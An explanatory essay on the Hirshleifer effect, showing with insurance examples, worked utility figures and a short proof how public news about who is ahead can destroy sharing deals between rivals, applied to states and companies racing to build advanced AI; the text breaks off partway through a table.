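# The Hirshleifer effect and how public information destroys insurance among AI rivals

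## Insurance between rivals who do not know who will win

The Hirshleifer effect is the loss of mutually beneficial insurance when information about an outcome becomes public before the parties have made a deal. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described it in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), and it can arise wherever people face a gamble they could have shared. States and companies racing to build advanced AI may face such a gamble, because most of the gains could go to whoever gets there first, and nobody can yet be sure who that will be. While the doubt lasts, the competitors have a selfish reason to sign a sharing deal, an agreement on how they will divide the gains whoever turns out to lead. Once a test result or a leak shows who is ahead, the likely winner has less reason to sign.

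### Before the fire and after it

Suppose a house worth $300,000 has one chance in a thousand of burning down this year, so the average loss is $300. The owner would rather pay $400 than live with the risk, and an insurer covering many such houses would pay out about $300 per house, so both gain from trading at that price. After a fire, no price benefits both sides. An insurer would want at least $300,000 to take over the loss, and the owner would gain nothing by paying that. A neighbour whose house is still standing has no reason to buy cover against that fire either.

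Knowledge of a fire ends the chance to insure against it. Marine insurers had to be precise about this because a ship could sink weeks before word reached port. Under Britain's *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, a policy written "lost or not lost" covers a loss that happened before the parties signed, unless the buyer knew about it and the insurer did not. Two parties can therefore still insure a ship that has already sunk, as long as neither knows.

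A fire at the MGM Grand Hotel in Las Vegas on 21 November 1980 led to more than 3,000 liability claims, and the company carried $30 million of liability cover, according to a court opinion published by Leagle. The company then bought another $170 million of cover for the fire that had already happened, according to Baginski, Corbett and Ortega's *Catastrophic Events and Retroactive Liability Insurance* (1991). The hotel's trial lawyer explains in Shernoff's *The Cases We Remember* why insurers sold it. Everybody knew about the fire, but insurers could still cover the remaining uncertainty about how much the claims would come to and how long they would take to pay, and they hoped to earn enough on the premium in the meantime.

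### Insurance without an insurer

Rivals can insure each other without an insurance company. In ordinary mutual insurance, members pay into a pot that compensates whoever suffers a loss. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses this as an everyday model for deals between great powers. Rivals competing for the same prize don't need the pot, because when one side loses, the other wins and has the money to compensate it. Each side can therefore get cover by promising to share the prize if it wins.

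Some baseball players have tried roughly this through a company called Pando Pooling, which puts them into small groups. Players owe nothing until they have earned $1.6 million in the major leagues, and then pay 10% of their salary to the others in their group. Logan Ice, a minor-league player, told Goldman and Malone in *Some Baseball Players Are Entering 'Income Pooling' Agreements To Fix Imbalance* that someone like him earns around $8,000 a year, while the few who establish themselves in the majors can earn millions. He concluded that the worst financial result of joining would be becoming very rich and giving some of the money away.

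Sports Illustrated's *Most Minor Leaguers Won't Reach MLB, So Why Not Share the Risk?* (2018) looked at the nine college pitchers drafted in the sixth round in 2002. One of them, Pat Neshek, was on course to earn $44 million in his career. If he had paid 5% to 10% of that into a pool, each of the others would have received a six-figure sum. Pando tries to group players with similar prospects, and every member has to accept every other, so the pool suits players who could each plausibly become the high earner. A player already certain of stardom would be paying for insurance he doesn't need. A player who merely believes he is certain of it will also see no need for insurance, and Goldman and Malone wondered whether irrationally confident athletes would want the policy.

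### What a coin flip is worth

Economists' standard measure of what the players gain is expected utility. They give each outcome a utility, a number for how much the person values it, then average those numbers, weighting each by the outcome's probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the rational choice under expected utility theory is the act with the highest expected utility.

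If a coin flip leaves someone with either 100 or 25 units of wealth, and their utility is the square root of their wealth, the two outcomes have utilities of 10 and 5 (the figures come from Forethought's appendix). The expected utility is therefore 7.5. The certainty equivalent of the flip is the sure amount that this person values exactly as much as the gamble, which is 7.5 squared, or 56.25. The flip pays 62.5 on average, so the person would give up as much as 6.25 to avoid the risk. Someone who prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average is risk-averse. This person is risk-averse because extra wealth adds less utility the more they have. Going from 25 to 62.5 adds about 2.9 to utility, while going from 62.5 to 100 adds only about 2.1.

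Now suppose the same coin flip decides which of two rivals, A and B, wins. They can leave things as they are, or agree that the winner will give the loser 37.5.

| | A, no deal | B, no deal | A, with deal | B, with deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 100 | 25 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Tails | 25 | 100 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The left half of the table shows what each party gets without a sharing deal. That outcome is worth 7.5 in utility to each party, and the deal is worth about 7.91. Total wealth is 125 in every row, with or without the deal, so the deal creates no wealth. It lets each party move some of its own wealth from the case where it would have plenty to the case where it would be short.

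A and B would also both sign some uneven splits. Each prefers any guaranteed amount above 56.25 to the coin flip. Since B gets whatever A does not, A's guaranteed amount has to lie between 56.25 and 68.75, or between 45% and 55% of the total. This range is the acceptable set, meaning all the deals that every party prefers to no deal, given what it knows when it signs. A wants its amount to be near the top of the range and B wants A's amount to be near the bottom, so they have to bargain.

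The width of the range, 12.5, is also the surplus, which is the total the parties have to share (125) minus the sum of their certainty equivalents (112.5). It is the most the two together would pay to have a deal. If drafting and policing the agreement cost them 13, they would do better to flip the coin.

The surplus exists only if at least one party dislikes risk. If neither disliked it, each would value the flip at its average of 62.5, the two values would add up to 125, and there would be nothing to gain. If only A disliked it, the surplus would be 6.25, with B in effect acting as A's insurer. The coin also has to pay them different amounts. If heads gave both of them 100 and tails gave both 25, splitting the total evenly would change nothing, because they would always have the same amount. And they have to sign before they see the coin. Afterwards the winner wants at least 100 and the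 loser at least 25, which uses up the whole 125.

### The argument applied to AI

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, gave an early version of this argument for AI. They looked for policies that people with very different values would all have more reason to want if superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human cognitive abilities, were on its way. One of their arguments borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which place in it they would occupy. Rawls's veil is a thought experiment, but the one they describe is partly real because nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive or who will build it, although they grant that some places are less likely than others. They add that most actors benefit less and less from each further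 unit of wealth, so most would gain from an insurance-like scheme that redistributed some of the gains.

They make the same point about power, arguing that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. Both options give power over one life on average, so the preference is pure risk aversion.

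Investors can protect themselves against some of the upheaval from AI by spreading their money around, but not all of it. Bostrom and colleagues note in a footnote that some of the assets that matter, such as stakes in secretive start-ups, are not for sale, and that a country committed to one industry cannot easily hedge against its decline. Military power is also hard to diversify. A government cannot buy shares in its rival's victory on any exchange, so only the rival can sell it that insurance.

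The best-known numerical version comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025). In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they imagine the United States and China agreeing in advance that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that both could accept because a state would value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources more than a 20% chance of all of them. Likewise, the front-runner would prefer 80% of a very large total to an 80% chance of everything and a 20% chance of nothing. They note that after the race, the winner no longer has an incentive to share.

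These two comparisons describe the two sides of one deal. Suppose the whole is worth 100, the loser gets nothing, and utility is still the square root. The side with a 20% chance of winning has an expected utility of 2, so its certainty equivalent is 4. The side with an 80% chance has a certainty equivalent of 64. Together these come to 68, which leaves a surplus of 32, and both sides would accept any deal that gives the weaker side between 4% and 36%. A 20–80 split is the midpoint of that range.

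It is less clear how far this arithmetic applies to governments and companies. For individuals, the square root is, if anything, a mild assumption. Its coefficient of relative risk aversion is 0.5, where 0 means indifference to risk, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis that assume 1.4. At 1.4, the coin flip between 100 and 25 is worth only about 45.5, and the surplus from pooling rises from 12.5 to about 34. But that figure describes people's attitudes to their own wealth. A government that wants its citizens to live well probably has similar preferences, since a modest share of an enormous economy would already pay for most of what they want. A leadership that cares only about total dominance would place no value on a fifth of the future, and would take the gamble over any split its rival could offer. The case for sharing deals therefore depends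 on both rivals valuing a partial share.

### Signing a deal and keeping it

The MGM Grand's insurers refused to pay when the hotel billed them. The hotel sued, and the case settled for $87.5 million, by Shernoff's account. Great powers have no such court to enforce their agreements. Forethought points out that a state that becomes confident of taking nearly everything has a strong reason to break its promise, and by then it may not worry much about sanctions or a damaged reputation. One remedy it discusses is keeping the two sides evenly matched as they grow, so that neither can win by a single defection. Another is jointly building an impartial military that is strong enough to deter cheating and is controlled by AI systems bound to enforce the terms.

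The question here is which deals the parties would sign, which is separate from whether such remedies would work. Unless stated otherwise, the parties are assumed to keep the deals they sign. News about who is ahead still undermines insurance, because a rival that expects to win can decline to sign.

The assumption is also less drastic than it looks, because a deal can be worth signing even if the other side might cheat. In the coin-flip example, a party that intends to honor the even split should accept it if it thinks the other side is at least about 72% likely to honor it too.

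## Hirshleifer's 1971 result

Hirshleifer's 1971 paper is mostly about inventors. Economists usually argued that markets produce too little research, because an inventor captures only part of what an invention is worth to everyone else. Hirshleifer pointed out that there is also an incentive to do too much. Someone who learns a fact before others can profit at their expense, even if the fact is of no use to society, so people may spend too much on finding things out. His argument about insurance takes up only a short passage in the middle of the paper, and it is easiest to follow after the simpler case that precedes it.

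### Weather, alloys and corn

Hirshleifer distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is early knowledge of something everyone will find out anyway, such as next year's weather. Discovery is knowledge of something that stays hidden until someone looks for it, such as the properties of a material or the millionth digit of pi. By this distinction, news about which rival will win an AI race is foreknowledge, because the race will eventually reveal the winner, while finding out whether a new training method works is discovery. Hirshleifer derives his results for foreknowledge, which is simpler, and then argues that they carry over to discovery with small changes.

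He also separates private information, which only one person has, from public information, which everyone has. The difference between them drives his main example.

The example has a single good, corn, and a large number of identical people. Each has 100 units of corn this year. Next year each will have 200 units if the harvest is good, which has a probability of 0.6, or 80 units if it is poor, which has a probability of 0.4. Their utility in each year is the natural logarithm of the corn they eat, which makes them more averse to risk than the square root does. Expected utility over the two years is therefore

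ln 100 + 0.6 × ln 200 + 0.4 × ln 80 = 9.5370.

People can also trade promises of corn. One kind of promise delivers a unit next year only if the harvest is good, and the other delivers a unit only if it is poor. The first costs 0.3 units of this year's corn and the second costs 0.5. A poor harvest is less likely, but the promise for it costs more because corn would be scarcer then. Everyone has the same corn, tastes and beliefs, so the prices settle where each person is content to keep what they have, and nobody trades.

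Now suppose an outsider tells everyone that the harvest will be good. Promises of corn in a poor harvest become worthless, and the price of a good-harvest promise rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Everybody would like to sell the worthless promises, but nobody will buy them, so each person still eats 100 units this year and 200 next year, as they would have without the news. Bad news wouldn't change what anyone eats either. Expected utility before the announcement is still 9.5370, so the community should pay nothing to hear it.

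A person who hears the same news alone does far better, because the old prices still hold. If the harvest will be good, this person can sell the 80 poor-harvest promises for 40 units of corn, buy 133.3 more good-harvest promises with them, and have 333.3 units next year instead of 200. If the harvest will be poor, the person can sell the good-harvest promises and buy enough poor-harvest promises to have 200 units instead of 80. Expected utility, before the person knows which news will come, rises to 10.2100. With logarithmic utility, this increase is as good as having 40% more corn in both years, whatever the harvest.

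The informed person gains even more by speculating. Their whole wealth, including this year's corn, is worth 200 units and buys 666.7 good-harvest promises at the old price. Once the news is public and the price reaches 0.5, those promises are worth 333.3 units. Expected utility is then 10.8830, about the same as having nearly twice as much corn throughout. The speculator therefore has a strong reason to publish the news after buying. Neither the trading nor the publication produces any corn, so the gains must come from everyone else.

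Hirshleifer's real-life example is Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly without success, to enforce the patent. Whitney was also the first to know about a machine that would change the price of cotton and the value of the land it grew on, so he could have tried to profit by betting on both. Hirshleifer grants that such bets would have been risky, because many other things could also have moved the price of cotton.

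### The price of silence

Public news has no value in the corn example, but it does no harm either, because the growers all do well or badly together and have no insurance to lose. The example therefore does not show the Hirshleifer effect. The growers are like the two rivals in the earlier coin flip if heads gave both 100 and tails gave both 25.

In an early version of the paper, *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1967) used the same growers and figures and concluded that the government should support industrial research less and industrial espionage more. He had not yet suggested that people might pay to avoid public news.

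Hirshleifer takes that step in the fifth section of the 1971 paper, where he lets people start with different holdings. Some own mostly promises that pay in one state of the world, and others own mostly promises that pay in the other. An announcement before they have traded makes one group rich and the other poor. He calls this a "distributive risk", which adds to the original risk about the harvest. Because nobody can tell beforehand which group the announcement will favour, risk-averse people would all prefer not to hear it yet. Hirshleifer concludes that they would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they have traded.

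He gives no figures for this, but an example with two growers can illustrate it. One farms a hillside and will harvest 100 units in a wet year and 25 in a dry one. The other farms a valley that floods, and will harvest 25 in a wet year and 100 in a dry one. Wet and dry years are equally likely. The numbers and the square-root utility are the same as in the earlier coin flip, so the growers gain from the same deal. The hill grower promises the valley grower 37.5 units if the year is wet, in return for 37.5 if it is dry, which leaves each with 62.5 either way.

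Suppose a forecaster who is never wrong announces the year's weather on the morning before the growers meet. If the year will be wet, the hill grower keeps all 100 units, because the valley grower can offer corn in return only in a dry year, and both now know the year will be wet. The night before the announcement, each grower faces the loss of a sure 62.5 units in exchange for a gamble worth 56.25, so each would give up as much as 6.25 units to keep the forecaster silent.

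Together the growers would pay up to 12.5, a tenth of the whole harvest, to prevent the announcement. This equals the surplus from the sharing deal, because the announcement destroys the entire deal. They have to agree on the payment before the forecaster speaks, since afterwards the lucky grower is glad to have heard the news in time to avoid sharing.

The amount each grower would give up to keep the forecaster quiet depends heavily on how badly the unlucky grower would do. If the lucky grower harvested all 125 units and the other harvested nothing, the gamble would be worth 31.25 units to each of them, so each would give up as much as half of their share of the pooled harvest.

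*The Analytics of Uncertainty and Information*, a later textbook by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Riley, has an even more extreme example. It keeps the average harvests of the 1971 paper but divides the corn between two equally numerous types of people. One type has 400 units in the first state and none in the second, and the other has none in the first and 160 in the second. If they trade before any news, the first type ends up with 240 units in the first state and 96 in the second, and the other type with 160 and 64, so everyone eats in both states. An exercise in the book is to work out whether either type would give up corn to keep the news back. With logarithmic utility, having no corn is infinitely bad, so both types would give up almost everything they had. That answer depends heavily on the choice of utility function, and square-root utility gives a more believable amount.

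The same authors also apply the argument to neighbours who were about to insure one another against fire. If someone offered to tell them beforehand whose houses would burn down, they might all refuse, even if the information were free. The authors add that the neighbours might accept if the warning came early enough to protect the houses.

Hirshleifer was not the first to see that information could do this kind of harm. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits the Belgian economist Jacques Drèze and describes Hirshleifer as formalising Drèze's argument in a model of a whole economy. In *Curriculum Vitae*, Drèze lists a 1960 article in French, "Le paradoxe de l'information", and notes that information can have negative value when several people are involved and that the article anticipates Hirshleifer's. The 1971 paper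 cites a later work by Drèze and Franco Modigliani on saving under uncertainty, but not this article.

### When the trade comes first

Hirshleifer also considered the case where people trade before the news comes out and can trade again afterwards. In the growers' example, both are already guaranteed 62.5 units when the forecaster makes the announcement. Under their agreement, the hill grower hands over 37.5 units in a wet year and receives 37.5 in a dry one. Neither would have paid anything to stop the announcement.

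| Order of events | What each grower ends up with | What that is worth beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade, with no announcement | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Announcement, then no trade | 100 or 25 | 56.25 |
| Trade, then announcement | 62.5 | 62.5 |

Hirshleifer called the second order of events the "more reasonable assumption". In his view, trading and news are both more or less continuous, so people will normally have adjusted to what they know before the next piece of news arrives. He kept the first order because it highlights how people react to public information.

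Hirshleifer expected public news to be harmful when it arrives before people have had a chance to trade, and he thought this was the less realistic case. Later summaries often leave out both points. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2017), in *Risk sharing with private and public information*, cite him for the conventional view that better information about people's future incomes harms risk sharing. The abstract of *The value of information in risk-sharing environments with unawareness* gives the standard result that public information has negative value for everyone when risk-averse people are fully insured. It cites Hirshleifer together with Schlee (2001), who proved a later theorem of this kind in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*. A reader who saw only these versions could easily think that Hirshleifer expected public news to be harmful as a rule.

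The growers may also be unsure whether the forecaster will speak before or after they meet. If they think both are equally likely, their prospects are worth about 59.3 units each, and each would pay about 3.2 units to be certain of meeting first. Paying the forecaster to wait until the afternoon would do them as much good as paying for permanent silence. Hatchondo quotes a similar conclusion from the economist Marshall, who wrote that people could afford to pay to delay the news as well as to suppress it.

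Trading before the news arrives gives complete protection only if people can trade promises about everything that matters to them. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that nobody needs to trade again after the news if people could already buy and sell promises for every good in every possible state, and if they correctly expected the relative prices of the promises that are still valid to stay the same. Fewer kinds of promise can be enough in principle, but people would then have to forecast later prices that they have no good way of working out, and Bikhchandani and colleagues find it implausible that they would manage it. A sharing deal between AI rivals could have gaps for simpler reasons. If the two sides agreed to divide the profits from AI but left out military power, they would still have no insurance against news about who would dominate militarily.

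Hirshleifer's preference for the second order of events makes sense for markets such as commodity exchanges, where people can trade at any time. It is harder to defend for an AI race, because two governments might need years to negotiate a deal that growers could settle in an afternoon, and news will keep coming out in the meantime. Until the rivals sign a deal, they are in the position of the growers who hear the forecast before they meet.

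### Rivals who both expect to win

Everything so far assumes that people agree about the odds. Disagreement makes people want more public information, and Hirshleifer thought this was probably a stronger influence than the wish to avoid it. His example is a horse race that costs $100 to run, where knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is sure his horse is the fastest expects to make $90 by betting on it, which is too little to pay for the race alone. Several such owners would split the cost, even though at most one of them can be right.

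Overconfidence would also keep the two growers from pooling. If each thinks the chance of weather that suits their own farm is above about 58%, both prefer the gamble to a guaranteed 62.5 units, though they might still agree to insure each other a little. If each puts that chance above two-thirds, they don't want even partial insurance. The hill grower would rather give up corn in a dry year to get more in a wet one, and the valley grower wants the opposite. They bet against each other instead, so there is no insurance for an early forecast to destroy.

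Public news can even help people like this if it brings their beliefs closer together. In Hatchondo's model, poorer investors have good reason to sell risky shares to richer ones, who are better able to bear the risk. But the poorer investors tend to be more optimistic about the shares, so they are reluctant to sell. Better information reduces the disagreement and makes them more willing to trade. The Hirshleifer effect is still present, and whether investors gain overall depends on which effect is larger.

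## Why earlier news shrinks the set of acceptable deals

The forecast ruins the growers' deal because one of them learns that sharing will leave them with less corn. News can ruin almost any kind of agreement among any number of parties in the same way. A short proof of this compares the conditions a deal has to meet if people sign before the news with those it has to meet if they sign afterwards.

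### The proof

Suppose the parties are waiting for a public signal, meaning news that every party sees and knows the others see. Let σ be one possible value of the signal, such as a forecast of a wet year, and let P(σ) be its probability. A plan lists what each party will receive in each state of the world after each possible signal. It may leave everyone with the no-deal outcome after some signals, so "share only if the forecast is dry" counts as a plan.

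Let Gᵢ(σ) be party i's gain from the plan after signal σ. This is the party's expected utility from following the plan minus its expected utility from no deal, both calculated using the odds given σ.

If the parties sign before the signal, each has to gain on average (or at least not lose):

P(σ₁)Gᵢ(σ₁) + P(σ₂)Gᵢ(σ₂) + … ≥ 0, for every party i.

If they sign after it, each has to gain at whichever signal arrives:

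Gᵢ(σ) ≥ 0, for every party i and every signal σ.

If a party's gain from a plan is at least zero after every signal, its average gain is also at least zero, so it would accept the plan beforehand too. But a party may accept a plan beforehand that it would reject after some signals, because a large gain after one signal can outweigh a loss after another. The plans acceptable after every signal are therefore a subset of those acceptable beforehand. With two parties and ten possible signals, a plan must meet two conditions if they sign before the signal and twenty if they sign after it.

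For the two growers, who have square-root utility and harvest 100 or 25 units depending on the weather, the even split gives these gains in utility:

| | After a wet forecast | After a dry forecast | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hill grower | −2.09 | +2.91 | +0.41 |
| Valley grower | +2.91 | −2.09 | +0.41 |

Both growers gain on average from the even split, so they sign if they meet before the forecast. After any forecast, one of them would lose by signing, so they never agree to the even split. No other split works either, because a perfect forecast leaves no surplus to share.

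A less reliable forecaster does less damage. If the forecast is "wet" and has a 70% chance of being right, the hill grower's prospects without a deal are worth the same as a guaranteed 72.25 units, and the valley grower's the same as a guaranteed 42.25. The surplus from a deal is then 10.5 units, down from 12.5 before the forecast. They could still agree, for example, that the hill grower gets 77.5 units and the valley grower 47.5, whatever the weather. But the night before the forecast, neither knows who will get 77.5. That gamble is worth about 61.6 units to each of them, so each has lost about 0.9 units even though they always reach a deal.

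More precise news adds conditions that a deal must meet. Suppose a new forecaster distinguishes "certainly wet" from "probably wet", where the old one just said "wet". A party's gain from a plan after the vague message is the average of its gains after the two precise ones. So if the parties would accept a plan after each precise message, they would also accept it after the vague one, but the reverse need not hold.

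This comparison is fair even though the growers with the vague forecast never hear the precise messages and can't make payments depend on them. For each kind of weather, they can replace the payments that would have followed the precise messages with the average of those payments, which risk-averse people like at least as much.

Campbell (2002), in *Blackwell's Ordering and Public Information*, proved a general result of this kind. It uses David Blackwell's definition, under which one signal is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can produce the second. Gottardi and Rahi (2012), in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, summarise a later version. In that version, for every division the parties could agree on with the better information, the worse information allows a division that they would all have preferred beforehand.

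The result is about the set of deals people could sign and doesn't determine which one they choose. Campbell notes that economists had found counterexamples in the outcomes of competitive markets. Bargaining can produce them too. If the hill grower is a much better negotiator and would hold the valley grower to 56.25 units before any forecast, the valley grower gains nothing from the early deal. If the 70% forecast somehow led them to split the surplus equally instead, the valley grower would welcome the forecast. Two AI rivals could likewise disagree about whether to publish a test result, even though publishing it shrinks the set of deals open to both.

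### Who is ahead and how much is at stake

News about an AI race can contain two kinds of information. Rank information shows who is ahead. Stakes information shows how large the gains or dangers are for everyone, whoever leads. A leaked score that puts one company's model far above its rivals' is mostly rank information. Evidence that AI will speed up drug discovery wherever people use it is mostly stakes information.

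The growers' forecast is pure rank information, since the total harvest is 125 units in any weather. Stakes information is often harmless. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two rivals wins 80% of the total, and they don't know whether that total is 125 or 1,250. Announcing the total doesn't stop them from agreeing to an even split. Whichever total they hear, neither knows who will win, so both prefer half of it to the coin flip.

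There may also be no risk about who wins. If each rival will get a fixed percentage of the total, and both have the same constant relative risk aversion (for example, if both have square-root utility), they can't gain by insuring each other. A bad outcome hurts both equally, relative to a good one, so neither can offer cover at a price the other would accept.

This changes if one party tolerates risk better. *Risk Sharing with Asymmetric Info* sets out a principle that goes back to the economist Karl Borch. If people share risks efficiently and have the same information, each person's final wealth depends only on the total, not on who was lucky. Their aversion to risk determines how they divide the total, and those who tolerate risk better should take more of its swings.

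For example, suppose A and B will each get 100 if AI turns out to be very valuable and 25 if it doesn't, with equal chances. A has square-root utility and B is indifferent to risk. A could agree to pay B 20 if the gains are large, in return for B paying A 18 if they are small. A then gets 80 or 43, which A values as much as a certain payoff of about 60.1, compared with 56.25 without the deal. B gets 120 or 7, so B's average rises from 62.5 to 63.5.

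A and B won't sign the deal if they first learn how large the gains are. After good news, A would give up 20 and get nothing in return, and after bad news, B would give up 18 and get nothing in return. So news about the size of the gains can destroy insurance between rivals such as a large, diversified economy and a small country that depends on one export, even if it doesn't reveal who is ahead.

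Schlee found conditions under which better information before trading makes everyone in a market worse off. The theorem assumes that people share risks in competitive markets. Gottardi and Rahi add that these markets are complete, meaning that people can trade promises that pay out in any possible state of the world. The theorem also assumes a representative agent, meaning that people's combined demand for these promises is the same as if one imaginary person owned all the wealth. This holds when everyone has the same beliefs and the same constant relative risk aversion.

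An imaginary owner of both farms can represent the two growers. This owner harvests 125 units in any weather, so the forecast doesn't matter to them, but each real grower would give up 6.25 units to avoid it. In Schlee's theorem, too, every actual person dislikes the information while the representative agent is indifferent. An economist who judged an AI announcement only by its effect on world output could miss the loss.

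### When early news does less harm

Earlier news shrinks the set of acceptable deals whatever the parties' attitude to risk, but this harms them only if they lose a deal they wanted. Two growers who were indifferent to risk would accept the even split before a perfect forecast and refuse it afterwards, but they would lose nothing because the split was worth no more to them than the gamble.

The proof also doesn't require the parties to agree about the odds. Each can use its own probabilities, and the later set still lies inside the earlier one as long as each expects to revise them sensibly. But when people disagree, some of the deals in the earlier set are bets. Suppose each grower is 80% sure that the weather will suit their own farm. Both would agree that whoever has the bad harvest pays the other another 10 units, because each expects to receive the payment. If wet and dry years are in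 fact equally likely, the bet cuts the value of each grower's prospects from 56.25 units to about 51.6, so a forecast that stopped them from betting would leave both better off.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* challenges the usual assumption that a trade is good if everyone involved prefers it. There are no odds that both growers could believe under which both would gain from their bet. The even split, by contrast, benefits both at the true odds, so losing it is a real loss. Two AI companies that are both sure of winning might likewise agree to terms that leave the loser worse off than no deal would. An early, credible test result would then protect them from a bad contract.

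News is also more useful if people can act on it. In the growers' example they can't, because nothing they do changes the harvest. Hirshleifer added a way to act on news to the original corn economy, where everyone is identical. Each person can give up one unit of corn this year to get 2.5 more next year, but has to decide in advance whether to prepare for a good harvest or a poor one. Without news, everyone prepares for a poor harvest, when corn will be scarcer. If a public forecast shows that the harvest will be good, each person switches and has 202.5 units instead of 200. Nobody had any insurance to lose, so the forecast makes everyone better off, but only by about as much as 0.4% more corn in both years would.

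People with different holdings have to weigh such gains against the insurance they lose. For the hill and valley growers, a perfect forecast before the meeting would have to raise both harvests by about 11%, whatever the weather, to make up for losing the even split. They would do even better to sign the deal first and hear the forecast afterwards, provided it still came in time to be useful.

Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, study the same conflict between better decisions and lost insurance in a model of a whole economy, where the value of information depends on which effect is larger.

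In *The Two Faces of Information*, Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021) assume that people have no insurance contracts to share risk. People can protect themselves by reacting to a shock (self-insurance) or by trading the risk with others (market insurance). Public information makes self-insurance easier, because people know what to prepare for, but it makes market insurance harder, because nobody wants to take on a loss that everyone expects. When market insurance works better than self-insurance, the public is better off without the news, even if it is free and perfectly accurate. Even without the news, people trade too little of the risk, because each of them ignores the benefits that their trading brings to the rest of the economy.

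A government that learns it is behind could self-insure by protecting its computer networks or by speeding up its AI programme. Protecting networks need not harm the rival, but speeding up does if only one of them can win. News that helps each government look after itself may therefore be worth much less to the two of them together.

Finally, the parties may already have a deal, which then replaces the no-deal outcome in the formulas because it is what each party gets if they sign nothing new. If it already shares the risks as well as possible, no new deal would be preferred by both after the news. Milgrom and Stokey's *Information, trade and common knowledge* describes an outcome like this in markets that open both before and after traders receive private information. Prices move enough to reveal what the traders have learned, but nobody trades again.

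This protection lasts only as long as the parties keep the deal. If a party can walk away without penalty after the signal, the deal has to leave it no worse off than it would be without the deal, whatever the signal, just as if the parties had not signed yet. In a wet year, the hill grower would keep to the even split only if it expected a penalty of at least 37.5 units for walking away.

Denderski and Stoltenberg study insurance contracts that courts can only partly enforce. They find that better public information does harm if people have no useful private information, but can help if they do. Kolotilin and Li (2020), in *Relational Communication*, study informal relationships that last because both sides benefit from continuing them, such as those between lobbyists and politicians. Adding public information generally makes these relationships worse.

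### Deals that cannot cover everything

The proof also assumes that a deal signed early can specify what happens after each possible signal. Real negotiators often can't write such a deal. They may not know how to describe some of the possibilities, or they may have no way to check which one has happened. If they wait for the news, they lose the chance to insure against what it reveals, but they may be able to write a better deal about whatever is still uncertain. Gottardi and Rahi call this gain the Blackwell effect.

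They separate it from the Hirshleifer effect with an example in which two parties face two independent shocks. Each shock transfers wealth from one party to the other, so the total never changes. There are four equally likely states of the world, but the parties can trade only two assets. Both parties have quadratic utility, so the harm from an uninsured swing in wealth is proportional to its square.

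Suppose the large shock moves 20 units and the small one moves 10, so that they do 400 and 100 points of harm if uninsured. With one choice of asset payoffs that fits the model, the parties can remove 90% of the harm from the large shock. They can't insure the small one at all, because they would have to trade in one direction if the large shock goes one way and in the opposite direction if it goes the other, and they don't yet know which way it will go.

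| What the parties learn before trading | Harm from the large shock | Harm from the small shock | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| How the large shock turned out | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| How the small shock turned out | 0 | 100 | 100 |

News about the large shock makes both parties much worse off, because they lose their insurance against it and gain only the ability to insure the small shock, which is worth far less. News about the small shock makes both better off, since they had no insurance against it to lose and knowing how it turned out lets them insure the large shock completely. The harm from early news therefore depends partly on whether the parties could have insured against what it reveals.

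Gottardi and Rahi then prove a more general result for economies with one good, two periods and risk-averse people who trade at market prices. If there are enough possible states for the number of assets and people, then for almost every such economy there is a small change in public information that makes everyone better off and another that makes everyone worse off. Eight states are enough for two people and two assets. The theorem doesn't show which changes help.

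AI rivals would bargain directly instead of trading at market prices, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as it stands. But there could easily be risks they can't insure. Two governments might know how to share tax revenue from AI but not how to write a clause about a weapon that doesn't exist yet. News about whose companies will earn the revenue would destroy the only deal they knew how to write, while news about the weapon would take away no insurance and might help them agree on how to share the revenue.

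Gottardi and Rahi also consider a planner who has the same assets and information as the market. In almost every economy with incomplete markets, the planner can respond to a change in information so that everyone is better off. In the example, after news about the large shock, the planner can keep the trades that the parties would have made without the news and add trades that insure against the small shock. Total harm then falls to 40, compared with 400 if the parties start trading only after the news.

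## How the acceptable splits narrow as one AI rival pulls ahead

News about an AI race will usually make one side somewhat likelier to win without settling the outcome, and the rivals will have to decide whether a sharing deal is still worth signing, and on what terms. An appendix to Forethought's paper on early agreements has a simple model of this decision for the United States and China. In the model, unless they agree to share, one of them is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to take nearly everything. Both have 10 units of resources today. The winner will end up with 10,000 and the loser with 1, and the two governments agree on each side's odds of winning.

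Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources. Multiplying resources by ten always adds 1 to utility, so 1 unit has a utility of 0, 10 units have a utility of 1, and 10,000 units have a utility of 4. If the US has a chance p of winning, its expected utility without a deal is

p × log₁₀ 10,000 + (1 − p) × log₁₀ 1 = 4p.

The side that wins with probability p has a certainty equivalent of 10^(4p), the amount whose logarithm is 4p. China wins with probability 1 − p, so its certainty equivalent is 10^(4(1 − p)). Each extra 25 percentage points of winning chance multiplies a side's certainty equivalent by ten. A 25% chance is worth a sure 10 units, a 50% chance 100, and a 75% chance 1,000.

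At even odds, the gamble pays about 5,000 units on average, but each side would swap it for any sure amount above 100. A deal has 10,000 units to divide, so the surplus is

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)),

which comes to 9,800 at even odds. It shrinks as one side pulls ahead:

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's certainty equivalent | Other side's certainty equivalent | Surplus | Leader's share in acceptable deals |
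| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
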